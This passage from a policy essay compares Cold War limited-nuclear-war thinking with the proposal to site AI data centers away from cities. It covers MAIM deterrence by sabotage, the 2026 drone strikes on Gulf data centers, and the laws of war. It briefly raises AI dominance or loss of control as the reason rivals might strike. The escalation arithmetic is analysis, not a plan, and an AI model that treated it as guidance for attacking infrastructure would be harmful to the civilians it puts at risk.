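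These explanations have different implications for a nuclear war. If Quester is right, a limit lasts until one leader sees an advantage in breaking it, and McNamara's reserve force was a reasonable attempt to remove that advantage. Legro's account is more worrying for 1962, because the Strategic Air Command had spent years preparing to destroy air bases and cities in one attack. Its officers might have taken a Soviet warhead on Chicago as a reason to carry out the plan they knew, even if the warhead had gone astray. If Sallagar is right, leaders can give up a limit in steps so small that they never decide to abandon it. His explanation is the best fit for the British evidence, since the list of permitted targets grew for two years before the Cabinet admitted what it was doing.

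Accidents are bound to test any such limit. If one raid in 100 hits a city by mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is 63 percent after 100 raids and 95 percent after 300. The limit therefore depends on governments overlooking mistakes, as Hitler did in May.

A nuclear mistake would be far harder to overlook than the stray bombs of 24 August, which killed four people. By the Pentagon's figures, a one-megaton warhead on a Soviet city would have killed about 250,000 on average. The British Cabinet could also debate from one day to the next whether to bomb Germany before approving it on 15 May, and no single raid could have crippled Britain in the meantime. A president might have only minutes to decide, and might fear losing his missiles if he waited.

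Nuclear weapons also give leaders a much stronger reason to be careful, but this did not reassure Sallagar. In the 1930s the British expected a German air attack to be a knockout blow, and they went to war anyway, perhaps because years of waiting for it had dulled their fear. He thought a few small nuclear strikes that drew no drastic response might similarly dull the fear of nuclear war.

### What leaders could see and control

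The Australian scholar Desmond Ball made the best-known case for the skeptics in *Can Nuclear War Be Controlled?*, which the International Institute for Strategic Studies published in 1981. A condensed version that Lin (1983) posted to an early online discussion list opens with Ball's complaint that American doctrine at first dealt with how to prevent a nuclear war and paid almost no attention to how to conduct one. Ball argued that the systems for commanding nuclear forces were far easier to destroy than the forces themselves. A country might have a thousand missiles in silos but only a few national headquarters, warning radars and transmitters able to reach submarines.

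The institute's annual survey had already judged that leaders would probably lack the information for full control once an exchange passed "50 to 100 nuclear detonations," according to the 1980 newspaper report *Doubts about nuclear war abilities*. The smallest of the five main options in the war plan Nixon inherited used about 2,500 warheads, at least 25 times as many. Some of the small options written after 1974 would have stayed below the threshold if the enemy's reply was equally small. The threshold is an untested expert judgment, but McNamara's opening strikes would have exceeded even one ten times higher.

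Other specialists agreed that governments had neglected the problem. In *Strategic Command and Control*, published by Brookings in 1985, Bruce Blair criticized American strategists for measuring deterrence by how many weapons would survive an attack, when those weapons would be useless without warning and orders. The physicist Ashton Carter, later a defense secretary, was more careful about the worst predictions. Carter (1985) wrote in *Scientific American* that analysts had begun to describe the weaknesses "in lurid detail", including the possibility that an attack would "decapitate" the American command and prevent any retaliation.

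A ceasefire would depend on six conditions, three on each side, so small weaknesses can quickly add up. Each side would need a leader who is alive and in contact with his forces, a fair idea of what has happened, and a way to get the order to every unit that could break the ceasefire.

| Chance that each condition holds | Chance that all six hold |
|---|---|
| 95% | 74% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 80% | 26% |
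| 60% | 5% |

The percentages are invented, and treating the conditions as independent understates the chance of a ceasefire, because a side that kept its headquarters would probably keep its radios too. Leaders could also try more than once. But even if each condition had an 80 percent chance of being met, which would be excellent for a headquarters under nuclear attack, the first attempt at a ceasefire would probably fail.

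Deliberate attacks on leaders and communications would make restraint less likely to survive. A country might attack a headquarters because it may control hundreds of missiles, so destroying it could save more lives than destroying any single silo. But the attack may kill or cut off the only people who could order a ceasefire, which was Jeremy Stone's objection to PD-59.

The threat can also do harm before any weapon explodes. A government that expects to lose its headquarters early may let junior commanders launch without further orders, or plan to fire at the first warning. Daryl Press, who has argued, together with Keir Lieber, that accurate weapons have made attacks on nuclear forces practical, wrote about this danger for the Institute for Security and Technology (2024). He thinks that other countries' command systems are now a greater source of danger than America's, and that those countries'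 efforts to protect their systems could lead to an arms race, or to an accidental or unauthorized nuclear war, especially during a crisis. His argument weakens the case for combining strikes on an enemy's weapons with a bargain over cities.

### Soviet willingness to fight a limited war

Even a perfect command system would not keep a nuclear war limited if the other side did not believe in limits. In *The Soviet Strategic Culture*, written for RAND, Jack Snyder (1977) traced Soviet thinking to the country's history, institutions and politics, and found that American ideas of limited nuclear war conflicted with deeply rooted Soviet beliefs. Soviet leaders might therefore ignore American notions of restraint when choosing targets and weapons.

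Snyder did not claim to know that they would. He warned that the evidence on Soviet doctrine was ambiguous, that even deep beliefs can slowly change as technology changes, and that the pressures of a crisis might matter as much as doctrine. The last warning matters because Churchill's beliefs about bombing changed within months once he was in charge of a losing war.

Snyder's study is stronger evidence than the Soviet government's public rejection of McNamara's offer in 1962, which had obvious propaganda uses. More evidence was available by 1989, when another RAND study, *Soviet Concepts and Capabilities for Limited Nuclear War* (Warner 1989), found some Soviet interest in limiting the use of nuclear weapons but no belief that a nuclear war could stay very small. Soviet doctrine still favored striking first in Europe, with enough weapons to be decisive. Yet Soviet leaders kept tight control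 over the first release of nuclear weapons, and Warner concluded that they could have observed many kinds of limits if they had chosen to. This was a change from the early 1960s, when Soviet forces may have had only one plan.

Writers also disagreed about which government would cope better. In *Information and Perception in Limited Strategic Conflict*, Strauch (1976) expected a limited nuclear war to bring surprises. He thought that Americans would adapt to them more easily, but that the collective Soviet leadership would probably be steadier. The American response would depend heavily on who was president. Sallagar likewise thought that a collective leadership was less likely to act on impulse than Hitler had been. Both judgments slightly favor the supporters of limited war, although a collective leadership depends more on working communications than a single leader does.

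### Proud Prophet

American officials tried out some of these ideas in June 1983 in a secret war game called Proud Prophet. Schelling had suggested the game and led the umpires. He had wanted to run a similar exercise under Kennedy, but McNamara opposed it.

The Pentagon has released the official report on the game with heavy cuts and without the findings. *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, a February 2026 War Room article by Frank Jones of the US Army War College, therefore relies mainly on people who took part. Its sources are a 2022 interview with Phillip Karber, who helped create the game, a book by Paul Bracken, who chronicled it, and an article by the journalist William Langewiesche. What follows comes from those accounts.

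Several hundred people played the war game for 12 days. Reagan's defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs made the main American decisions in secret, through stand-ins. In the game, Soviet forces attacked West Germany, first with a biological weapon and then with tanks and chemical weapons. When they began to break through, Weinberger ordered the use of small nuclear artillery shells. The Soviet team responded with similar weapons, and the front stabilized.

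Both sides went on to larger weapons, although a supporter of limited war would have expected them to stop before that, and then to missiles and bombers aimed at military targets. Those strikes also damaged cities, and the war grew much wider. The two sides explained their actions over a working hotline, but neither believed the other. In the end Weinberger followed NATO doctrine and ordered a general nuclear attack that included cities and industry. About half a billion people died in the game.

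Bracken recalls that Weinberger and the chairman afterward abandoned several ideas, including the early use of nuclear weapons and launching missiles on warning of an attack. They had expected Soviet leaders to accept a ceasefire after limited American strikes, but the Soviet team did not accept one.

The game is useful evidence that senior American officials could follow their own plans into a war they did not want. It is much weaker evidence about Soviet leaders, because Americans played them. The Soviet team used Soviet war plans as American experts understood them, so any exaggeration of Soviet rigidity by those experts would have carried over into the game. The accounts also disagree in places. Karber remembers the Soviet side answering limited strikes with massive retaliation, but in Jones's summary the Americans ordered the last and largest attack. Jones adds that games in 2004 and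 2018 ended in much the same way.

NATO's Able Archer 83 exercise that November is even weaker evidence, because its purpose was to practice the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, so the scenario had to escalate. In the scenario, which the National Security Archive has published, a limited nuclear attack fails to stop the invaders and NATO commanders order much wider use.

### Limits that have held

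The best reply to the skeptics is that enemies have kept limits in other wars, often without discussing them. Schelling's favorite example, discussed in *Arms and Influence*, was Korea. American aircraft did not bomb the Chinese bases across the Yalu River, the communist side left American bases in Japan alone, and nobody used nuclear weapons. No treaty set these limits, and they held while the two sides were killing each other's soldiers in huge numbers. Schelling thought such limits lasted because they were simple. Everyone can see a river and knows whether a bomb is nuclear. Banning gas entirely also avoids arguments about how much is allowed.

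Another of Legro's examples was gas, which Britain and Germany both prepared to use in the Second World War but never used against each other on the battlefield. He found several incidents that might have started a gas war. In December 1943 German bombers hit an American ship in the Italian port of Bari that was secretly carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs. The raid and the gas killed about 1,000 civilians as well as soldiers. The Allies censored medical reports and tried to hide what had happened. When that became impossible, they prepared a statement repeating that they would not use gas first.

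Legro explains this with culture again. British officers disliked gas and German officers thought it slowed their armies down, so neither wanted an excuse to use it. Fear of retaliation explains some of the incidents at least as well. In 1942 British commanders played down Japan's use of gas in China because they thought India was vulnerable to a gas attack. But the British chiefs still refused to accept the evidence in 1944, when India was no longer at risk, which supports Legro's explanation.

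Commitments to allies also put the restraint on gas at risk. In 1942 Churchill promised Stalin that the Allies would use gas against Germany if Germany used it on Soviet troops. His military chiefs were alarmed, partly because they had no way to check a Soviet claim of a gas attack. A no-cities bargain that covered allies would raise the same problem.

Schelling's point about simplicity counts against the no-cities doctrine. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (2013) quotes the strategist Herman Kahn on the "very large and very clear" firebreaks between nuclear and conventional war. It also quotes Schelling, who said in 2005 that the most spectacular event of the past half century was one that did not occur, since 60 years had passed without nuclear weapons "exploded in anger." Both men meant the line between using nuclear weapons and not using them, which any nuclear war has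 already crossed.

The line around cities is much less clear, because so many bases are in or near them. That makes it more like the limit on bombing that failed in 1940, when each side had to decide what counted as a military target, than the limit on gas that lasted until 1945. A limit based on geography might last longer. If Jones's summary is right, the players in Proud Prophet left the continental United States and nearly all of the European Soviet Union alone until the final attack, long after their strikes had begun damaging cities elsewhere. The line around cities would also be clearer if military targets were far from towns, as China's new silos are.

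### Evidence that would settle the question

War games could test the two views better than they have so far if umpires ran the same crisis many times, with the players' communications intact in some runs and cut in others. If players usually stopped when they could talk and failed to when they could not, Ball's explanation would be right, and governments could reduce the danger by protecting their command systems. If players kept escalating with the hotline open, as Karber remembers, the main problem would be distrust, which better communications would not solve. The results would mean little unless Russian and Chinese officers played their own sides, which neither government is likely to allow.

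Russian or Chinese war plans would also be useful evidence. Plans with small options that left out cities would strengthen the supporters' case, while plans that allowed only one large attack would nearly refute it. Tests of command systems could show whether orders still got through after some headquarters and transmitters stopped working, though no test could safely include nuclear explosions.

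None of this would show what leaders would do after losing a city. The only nuclear attacks in war, in 1945, were on a country that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, and nuclear-armed states have never used the weapons against each other. Even a nuclear war would not settle the question, because skeptics could attribute an early end to luck, and supporters could blame a failure to stop early on the particular leaders or their plans.

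## The proposal to build AI data centers away from cities

Nuclear planners had little control over where cities and military bases were. Companies are still planning many of the largest AI data centers, so they could choose sites with few people nearby. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recommended this in their March 2025 paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data.

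The paper's central idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The first country to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, might be able to dominate all the others, or might lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Its rivals would therefore have reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded. They might begin with covert interference, move on to cyberattacks, and bomb the data centers if nothing else worked. The paper predicts that the threat of sabotage would deter governments from seeking AI dominance.

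The paper lists "placement of AI infrastructure far from population centers" among the measures for keeping such a standoff stable, along with clear escalation ladders and openness about data centers. According to the paper, the superpowers put missile silos and command facilities far from large cities, a principle it calls city avoidance. It concludes that large AI data centers also belong in remote areas, so that an attack on one would not endanger a city. The paper spends only a few sentences on siting and sets no minimum distance.

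Hendrycks and his co-authors use city avoidance to decide where a country should put its own AI data centers, whereas McNamara used it to decide which enemy targets to attack. Their claim that the superpowers kept nuclear facilities away from cities is only partly right, since many bomber bases and command bunkers were in or beside them.

The authors have done little with the idea since. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* repeated the advice when it summarized the paper. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) leaves siting out of its list of stabilizing measures, though this may mean little, because it was a reply to critics who had mostly raised other problems. It also says that the biggest data centers are too large and give off too much heat to go underground easily, and that countries should avoid protecting AI projects in ways a rival could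 see as a drastic escalation. Remote siting fits that advice well, because it leaves the data center open to attack but with fewer people around it.

### What distance could save

A conventional missile that hits a data center would kill mainly the people working there. Building data centers away from cities would help protect residents from missiles that miss and from the debris of missiles shot down overhead. Distance would help far more in a nuclear attack, which some critics of MAIM think is the only kind that could work on a large scale. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recalls that he and two RAND colleagues had objected that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. They meant this as a reason to doubt the threat, but if a government carried it out anyway, the location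 of the data centers would largely determine how many people died.

The NRDC estimates that a 100-kiloton warhead could start fires across about 64 square kilometers. An area that size would contain 96,000 people in a suburb with 1,500 people per square kilometer, but 640 in farmland with 10 people per square kilometer (both densities are illustrative). Fallout from a ground burst could still reach towns 100 miles away, so distance protects people much better from fire than from radiation.

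Remote siting could also protect civilians' electricity. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute, point out that data centers depend on local power, water and data lines, which an enemy could attack too. Near a city, homes and hospitals may use the same lines. A remote campus with its own power plant could lose all its electricity without causing a blackout elsewhere.

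The best argument for the proposal, though, is about whether an attack leads to war. Suppose a conventional strike kills 200 people if the data center is near a city and 20 if it is remote, and that either strike has a one-in-100 chance of starting a war that kills a million. The risk of war adds 10,000 expected deaths in both cases, for totals of 10,200 and 10,020. With these invented numbers, the 180 lives saved near the site barely change the total, and remote siting would do more harm than good if it made an attack even 2 percent more likely.

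The result changes if a government that has lost 20 people is less likely to go to war than one that has lost 200. If remote siting halves the chance of war, expected deaths per attack fall to 5,020, and an attack would have to become about twice as likely to cancel the benefit. The case for remote siting therefore depends mainly on whether fewer deaths would make retaliation less likely, and nobody has good evidence on that for data centers.

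Building data centers away from cities would probably make an attack on them somewhat more likely, because a government would find it easier to order a strike that killed few civilians. Supporters of MAIM can see this as an advantage, since a more believable threat may stop a dangerous project from starting. For anyone who doubts that the threat would deter, the higher chance of an attack is a drawback.

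### Hiding, dispersing or protecting data centers instead

Most critics have challenged MAIM as a whole. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubts that it resembles nuclear deterrence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) questions whether rivals could see each other's progress, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that deterrence based only on missile attacks would be dangerously unstable. Few critics have responded directly to the siting proposal, but some of the alternatives critics suggest conflict with it.

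Mazarr wants the United States to ensure that a preemptive strike on its AI industry would fail. He suggests hiding, dispersing and defending parts of the industry, strengthening its buildings and keeping spare capacity. He also proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He does not discuss distance from cities. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also written for RAND, likewise recommends making the AI industry better able to survive disruption.

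Mazarr disagrees with Hendrycks and Khoja about what keeps the peace. Hendrycks and Khoja want each side's most dangerous projects to stay visible and easy to disrupt, and warn that a secret, heavily protected race would cause panic. Mazarr thinks a country is safer if its rival knows that an attack would achieve little. Remote siting alone would not satisfy him, because it does nothing to make an attack fail, but it is compatible with most of his measures. For example, a company could build several well-protected data centers in thinly populated places.

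Dispersing data centers makes remote siting harder. Twenty small data centers would limit the loss from any one strike, but finding twenty remote sites with enough power is harder than finding one, and some would probably end up near towns. AI companies have also been building larger sites. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, more than tripling each year. It adds that larger sites make it easier to train more capable models.

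Vogt and Kollars describe other drawbacks. Companies in Taiwan are building data centers in the south of the island, away from Taipei, where most analysts expect an invasion to concentrate. The new sites could give China a reason to fight in the south as well. The south is also heavily populated, with more than four million residents in the cities of Kaohsiung and Tainan combined. In northern Europe, where cool weather and cheap power attract builders, Vogt and Kollars expect that Russia may look for ways to threaten distant data centers without open war. Sabotage might be easier where fewer people would notice it.

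The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) treats physical attacks as a growing danger because federal agencies and infrastructure operators have begun to rely on AI for daily decisions and emergencies. It proposes designating AI data centers as a critical infrastructure sector and adding backup capacity. Those steps would help a hospital or power company keep working after an attack, which building data centers away from cities would not do.

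### Where the largest AI data centers are

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks sites by the power available to their computers. The largest in November was the site Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, had about 946, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had about 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch works partly from satellite images and permits and expects about 80 percent of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

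The largest sites by planned capacity are in a wide range of places:

| Data center | Planned power, in megawatts | Expected completion | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 | 2028 | Mount Pleasant, beside the city of Racine |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,925 | 2028 | Small Indiana town west of South Bend |
| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | 1,750 | 2028 | Desert near El Paso, Texas |
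| Meta Hyperion | 1,632 | 2028 | Farmland in northeastern Louisiana |
| Colossus 2 | 1,531 | 2027 | Memphis, Tennessee |

Hyperion and Colossus 2 will be about the same size, but Hyperion is in a parish of about 20,000 people and Colossus 2 is in a city of about 600,000. The Abilene site is harder to classify because it is about 150 miles west of Fort Worth, but about 130,000 people live in Abilene itself. *Superintelligence Strategy* doesn't specify a minimum distance from cities, so nobody can say whether the Abilene site follows its advice.

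Some proposed campuses would be much larger and more isolated. Vogt and Kollars mention a 7.2-gigawatt project on 13,000 acres in Montana and another on 40,000 acres in rural Utah. The Utah site would cover more than twice the area of Manhattan and have its own gas pipeline and nine-gigawatt power station. Neither project is among the five largest planned sites listed by Epoch, which counts a site only if construction has started and the project has a significant chance of being finished. The largest, most remote campuses may therefore never be built at the size their developers announced.

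Figures for data centers of every kind, most of them much smaller, seem to contradict each other. *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas*, a Pew Research Center analysis (Seets and Radde, 2026), found that 87 percent of operating American data centers are in urban areas but 67 percent of planned ones are in rural areas. Yet NYU Tandon's *Inside the Urban Machine* reports that 97.5 percent of 4,283 data centers are in metropolitan or micropolitan areas, and that the rest are on average only 8.5 miles from the nearest urban edge.

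Much of the difference comes from definitions. As The Daily Yonder explains, the Census Bureau definition that Pew used counts the thinly populated outskirts of metropolitan counties as rural, while the federal definition based on metropolitan areas does not. A data center in a cornfield 20 miles from Columbus, Ohio, could be rural under the first definition and metropolitan under the second. NYU Tandon's remark that the cloud "lives downtown" is therefore an overstatement. Neither study reports how many people live within a few miles of each large AI site, which would be the most useful measure for remote siting.

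According to Pew, about 38 percent of Americans live within five miles of an operating data center of any kind, and completing every planned one would raise this only to 42 percent. New data centers are therefore mostly going to places with few people or places that already have one. But if companies built all of the roughly 1,550 planned data centers and closed none of the existing ones, about 69 percent of American data centers would still be urban.

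Moving an existing site is unrealistic. Epoch estimates, according to TechSpot, that construction at Prometheus, Meta's data center in the Columbus suburb of New Albany, has already cost $18 billion. A distance rule could realistically apply only to new sites and perhaps to large expansions.

### What decides the location

Researchers at NYU Tandon found that local generating capacity was the best predictor of where American data centers are. The need for power often draws builders toward farmland, where energy tends to be cheaper, but it can also draw them toward cities. When a coal plant near a city closes, its heavy power lines stay, and a data center can connect to them. The government has designated some areas for clean-energy investment, often because a coal plant or mine closed there. Data centers under development are twice as common in cities that overlap with these areas as in other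 cities.

The researchers also found that data centers cluster where computer workers and fast internet connections are plentiful, which favors cities. Water shortages had less influence than the cooling systems' heavy water use would suggest. Land matters more as sites grow, since few cities have thousands of empty acres. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* notes that AI companies have favored states with more natural gas and less red tape. According to Data Center Frontier's *The Rural Data Center Boom Comes Into Focus*, residents now scrutinize projects' environmental and long-term economic effects more closely, so a remote site does not guarantee easy approval.

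Being close to users used to be a strong reason to build data centers in cities, and for some services it still is. Banks and hospitals want fast responses and often rent space in data centers run by other companies. Energy Capital HTX describes research that found at least one such data center in every American metropolitan area with more than 700,000 people.

Distance matters less for AI because a model takes much longer to respond than a signal takes to travel. A signal takes about 20 milliseconds to travel 2,000 kilometers through optical fiber and back. If a chatbot takes five seconds to answer, moving its data center that far away lengthens the wait by less than half a percent. Training a model is even less sensitive to distance because no customer is waiting for a response. Epoch mentions self-driving cars and AI-driven video games as possible exceptions.

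Most AI work could therefore move far from cities with little effect on users, as long as the new site had power, workers and good data lines. The proposal would cost fairly little for new AI data centers, and less than for ordinary cloud computing. The government could also encourage building them on its own land. In 2025 the Energy Department asked for advice about putting AI infrastructure on its land, and RAND's *Locating AI Data Centers on DOE Land* (2025) responded with comments on energy supply and other practical problems.

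Epoch AI notes that the same AI data center may develop, train and run models. This complicates the proposal, because a rival that bombed a data center to stop a training run might also cut off the businesses using it.

### The strikes on data centers in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit data centers belonging to Amazon Web Services, the world's largest cloud computing company. Amazon said that drones had "directly struck" two facilities in the United Arab Emirates and that a drone landing nearby had damaged a third in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). Kahn (2026), also in *Fortune*, counted all three as struck. The *Laconia Daily Sun* said it was less clear whether Iran had meant to hit the Bahrain facility.

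The strikes damaged the buildings and interrupted their power, and water from the fire suppression systems caused further damage, according to Brookings. AWS divides its facilities in the Emirates into three groups, called availability zones, so that customers can keep working if one group fails. Two of the three went offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. EnterpriseAM reported that the standard backup arrangements failed because two zones were down, and that full repair was still at least a day away the following night.

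IBTimes UK's *Amazon AWS Data Centres Hit by Iranian Drone Strikes* describes residents of the Emirates who found the day after the strikes that they could not pay taxi drivers, get meals delivered or check their bank balances. It puts the number in the millions without explaining how they were counted. That figure is possible in a country of about 11 million people, but reports of failed banking and payment apps are firmer evidence than the total.

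Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility. According to Millennium Post, they told Iranian state media that they wanted to find out how much the data centers were helping the enemy's military and intelligence services. The US military had used AI to help plan its attacks on Iran, so Iranian commanders may have believed that the data centers were involved. Cobb County Courier's *Why Iran targeted Amazon data centers* found it unclear whether American forces had used them. A month later, another attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai, and Iran then declared 18 large technology companies legitimate targets.

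The Uptime Institute, which studies and certifies data centers, called the March strikes the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size. Earlier wartime attacks on data centers had been digital. In 2024, for example, Ukrainian hackers destroyed data at a Russian center with military links.

These attacks are good evidence that a government at war will bomb commercial data centers. They provide much less evidence about MAIM, because Iran was retaliating for an attack on its own territory and none of its stated reasons concerned a race to superintelligence. They are also weak support for remote siting. The civilian harm in these reports came mostly from lost services, and the payment apps would still have failed if the data centers had been far from cities. Copies of the banks' systems in another country would have helped more than remote siting.

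Separating military and civilian computing might also have helped. The international lawyer León Castellanos-Jankiewicz told The Intercept (2026) that putting military systems on a cloud shared with civilians could raise legal concerns if it makes a strike more likely or increases the harm to civilians. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Opinio Juris, 2026), which describes the Iranian strikes as probable war crimes, stresses how much military computing and daily civilian life now depend on the same buildings.

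The reasoning behind the no-cities doctrine also applies to training superintelligent AI. If a company trained its most powerful models at remote sites used for nothing else, a strike on one would kill few people and leave the banks working. But the company would lose the income from renting out idle chips between training runs. A rival could also more easily identify such a site as a threat and justify bombing it.

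## What the nuclear record implies for AI data centers

Remote siting is an easier policy than McNamara's no-cities doctrine because a government can move its own data centers without a rival's help, whereas McNamara needed Soviet planners to change where they aimed their weapons. But data centers differ from cities and missile silos in ways that *Superintelligence Strategy* barely discusses, so much of the comparison with 1962 rests on inference.

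### Moving the target instead of the aim

McNamara's offer could protect people in Chicago only if Soviet leaders believed it and were able to hold back. But a conventional missile aimed at a data center is very unlikely to reach a family living 100 miles away, even if the attacker distrusts their government or doesn't care about civilians.

The nearest Cold War precedent for siting data centers away from cities may be a Soviet argument. Sokolovsky's team wrote that if the Americans were serious about sparing cities, they would start moving their own bases out of them. The team probably meant this as a taunt, but it was a better test of American intentions than a speech, because anyone could have seen whether the bases moved.

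Moving a data center protects people only from attacks on that data center, and some need for trust remains. Suppose a country has one large data center in a desert and another beside a city. Its rival thinks there is a 90 percent chance that a superintelligence project is in the desert and a 10 percent chance that it is near the city. If frightened, the rival might bomb both. The people in the city are much safer only once the rival can rule out the site near them. This is a good reason to combine remote siting with the inspections that *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes for telling dangerous projects from ordinary services.

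AI work is also much easier to move than a missile silo. A ten-terabyte file, big enough for a very large model, takes about 13 minutes to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second line. A company that feared an attack could copy a half-trained model to servers near a city and continue training there, if it had enough chips. A siting rule would therefore have to cover where companies do the most dangerous work as well as where they build data centers.

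### Harm far from the building

Missile silos in thinly populated areas still endangered millions of people downwind, because a nuclear attack on the silos would have spread fallout. A conventional missile strike on a data center would produce no fallout, so distance would protect people far better.

Building data centers far from cities doesn't protect them from hackers, who can corrupt a training run in Nevada as easily as one in Chicago. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls physical attacks on data centers "likely unnecessary", and lists the power plants that supply them as possible targets for both hackers and missiles. If a plant also serves a town, an attack on it could cut off the town's electricity, however far away the data center is.

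Online services can also fail no matter how far the data center is from their users. In 2021 a fire at a single data center in Strasbourg took down more than 3.6 million web pages, according to Opinio Juris. A remote location would not have kept those pages online. The Gulf strikes disrupted banking and payments in the same way.

Civilians rely on data centers for services such as banking, whereas no such service depended on a Minuteman missile. This is probably the largest gap in the analogy with silos. Siting a data center the way the superpowers sited their missiles would protect its neighbors, but its users could still lose the services they rely on.

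### A target that may become more dangerous

McNamara could use Soviet cities as hostages because they had not been destroyed. Under MAIM, the threat is against the data center itself, and a rival that destroys it can no longer use it to bargain. To discourage retaliation, the rival would have to threaten something else. The highest step on the escalation ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy* includes attacks on many data centers and threats against assets unrelated to AI. Some of those assets would presumably be in cities, so a war that began with attacks on data centers in the desert could spread to cities.

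In the 2026 Gulf war, retaliating in kind did not persuade Iran to leave data centers alone. According to *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026), American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centers in Tehran on 5 March in response to the Iranian strikes. Iranian news agencies then published a list of dozens of regional facilities, including data centers, as "enemy technology infrastructure". Both sides were already at war, so the episode is weak evidence of how a peacetime attack would end.

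*Superintelligence Strategy* compares leaving data centers open to attack with the 1972 treaty that limited missile defenses and kept both superpowers vulnerable. The comparison holds in part, because a government that values its data centers has a reason not to provoke a rival that can destroy them. But a rival would threaten a data center because of what its owner might build there, while the Americans threatened Leningrad even though the city was no danger to them.

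That makes waiting riskier. Leningrad would not have become more dangerous over a few days, but a training run might finish in that time. Suppose a rival's leaders think a project has a 2 percent chance each month of giving its owner lasting dominance, which they consider as bad as 10 million deaths. For them, each month of waiting is then as bad as 200,000 expected deaths. If a conventional strike has a 1 percent chance of starting a war that kills a million people, its expected toll is only 10,000 deaths. With these invented numbers, they would have a strong reason to strike at once.

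If a rival puts the monthly chance of success at one in 10,000, each month of waiting carries an expected toll of only 1,000 deaths, and there is time to negotiate. A project far from completion is therefore fairly safe to leave alone, but one near completion resembles a bomber about to take off, which Schelling's reasoning treated as an urgent target. Putting the data center in a desert doesn't change this. Inspections might help if they showed that a project was further from success than the rival feared, though they could also show that it was closer.

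### Why a government might refuse to separate them

Some governments may prefer to keep civilians near their data centers because civilians can deter an attack. *Precautions against the effects of attacks in urban areas* (Jensen, 2017) cites a *New York Times* report on Raqqa, the Syrian city where the Islamic State had its headquarters. American officials thought an airstrike on a building there was too likely to kill the prisoners inside, and they had similar concerns about six buildings nearby. The paper also cites allegations that Iraq scattered military helicopters through residential areas during the Gulf War of 1990–91 and parked fighter aircraft near the ancient temple of Ur.

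This protection works only against an attacker who wants to avoid killing civilians, and it weakens as the attacker grows more afraid. A government worried about losing its independence to a superintelligent AI might accept many more civilian deaths than American officials would to destroy a headquarters in Raqqa. A government whose data centers are already near civilians could benefit from human shielding without adopting it as a policy, by leaving them in place and truthfully saying that moving them would be expensive.

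A weaker country would have another reason to refuse, much like the Soviet objection to McNamara's rule. Suppose one country has 20 large AI data centers, its rival has four, and each country can quickly destroy four remote sites. If all the sites are remote, the stronger country could lose a fifth of its data centers and the weaker country could lose all of its own. If every site is beside a city and both governments hesitate to bomb cities, the weaker country may keep all four.

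If the weaker country refused to move its data centers, the stronger one could still move its own and make its own people safer, which is an advantage over the no-cities bargain. But the stronger country might not want its data centers in open desert while its rival's were surrounded by apartments. If it insisted that both sides move, remote siting would become a bargain between unequal rivals, with many of the problems the no-cities doctrine had in 1962.

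Moving data centers away from cities might also look like preparation for conflict or make rivals more willing to consider an attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that a government project to build superintelligence in a "desert compound" would be easy to see by satellite, vulnerable to preemptive attack and certain to "raise alarm". But the alarm would come mainly from the project's aim of dominating other countries, and the same project would cause about as much alarm in Chicago. Building data centers, like moving bases in the 1960s, takes too long to signal that an attack is near, and a country that put all its large data centers in remote places would give rivals little reason to suspect any one of them. The lower civilian death toll is a more serious concern because it could tempt a rival to attack. Defenders of remote siting can reply that some attacks would happen anyway and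 would then kill fewer people, but they cannot show that this benefit outweighs the added risk of attack.

### The law on separation and shared buildings

The 1977 treaty that spells out the rules of distinction and proportionality for wars between states is called Additional Protocol I. These are its most relevant rules for data centers, from the text published by the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, which keeps the treaty's official records:

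| Article | Rule |
|---|---|
| 51(5) | Attackers must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, or bomb separate targets in a town as if they were one. |
| 51(7) | Governments must not use civilians to shield military objectives. |
| 51(8) | One side's violations do not release the other from its duties toward civilians. |
| 52(2) | An object is a military objective only if it makes "an effective contribution to military action" and attacking it offers "a definite military advantage". |
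| 52(3) | In case of doubt, attackers must presume that a normally civilian object is not serving the military. |
| 58 | "To the maximum extent feasible", governments must try to move civilians away from military objectives and avoid placing those objectives in or near densely populated areas. |

The list of parties in the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Protocole additionnel aux Conventions de Genève du 12 août 1949* has 174 entries, including China, Russia, Britain, France, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed the treaty in 1977 but never ratified it, and India, Israel and Turkey are not on the list. As the Lieber Institute's *Military Objectives by Location* explains, the treaty does not directly bind states that have not ratified it.

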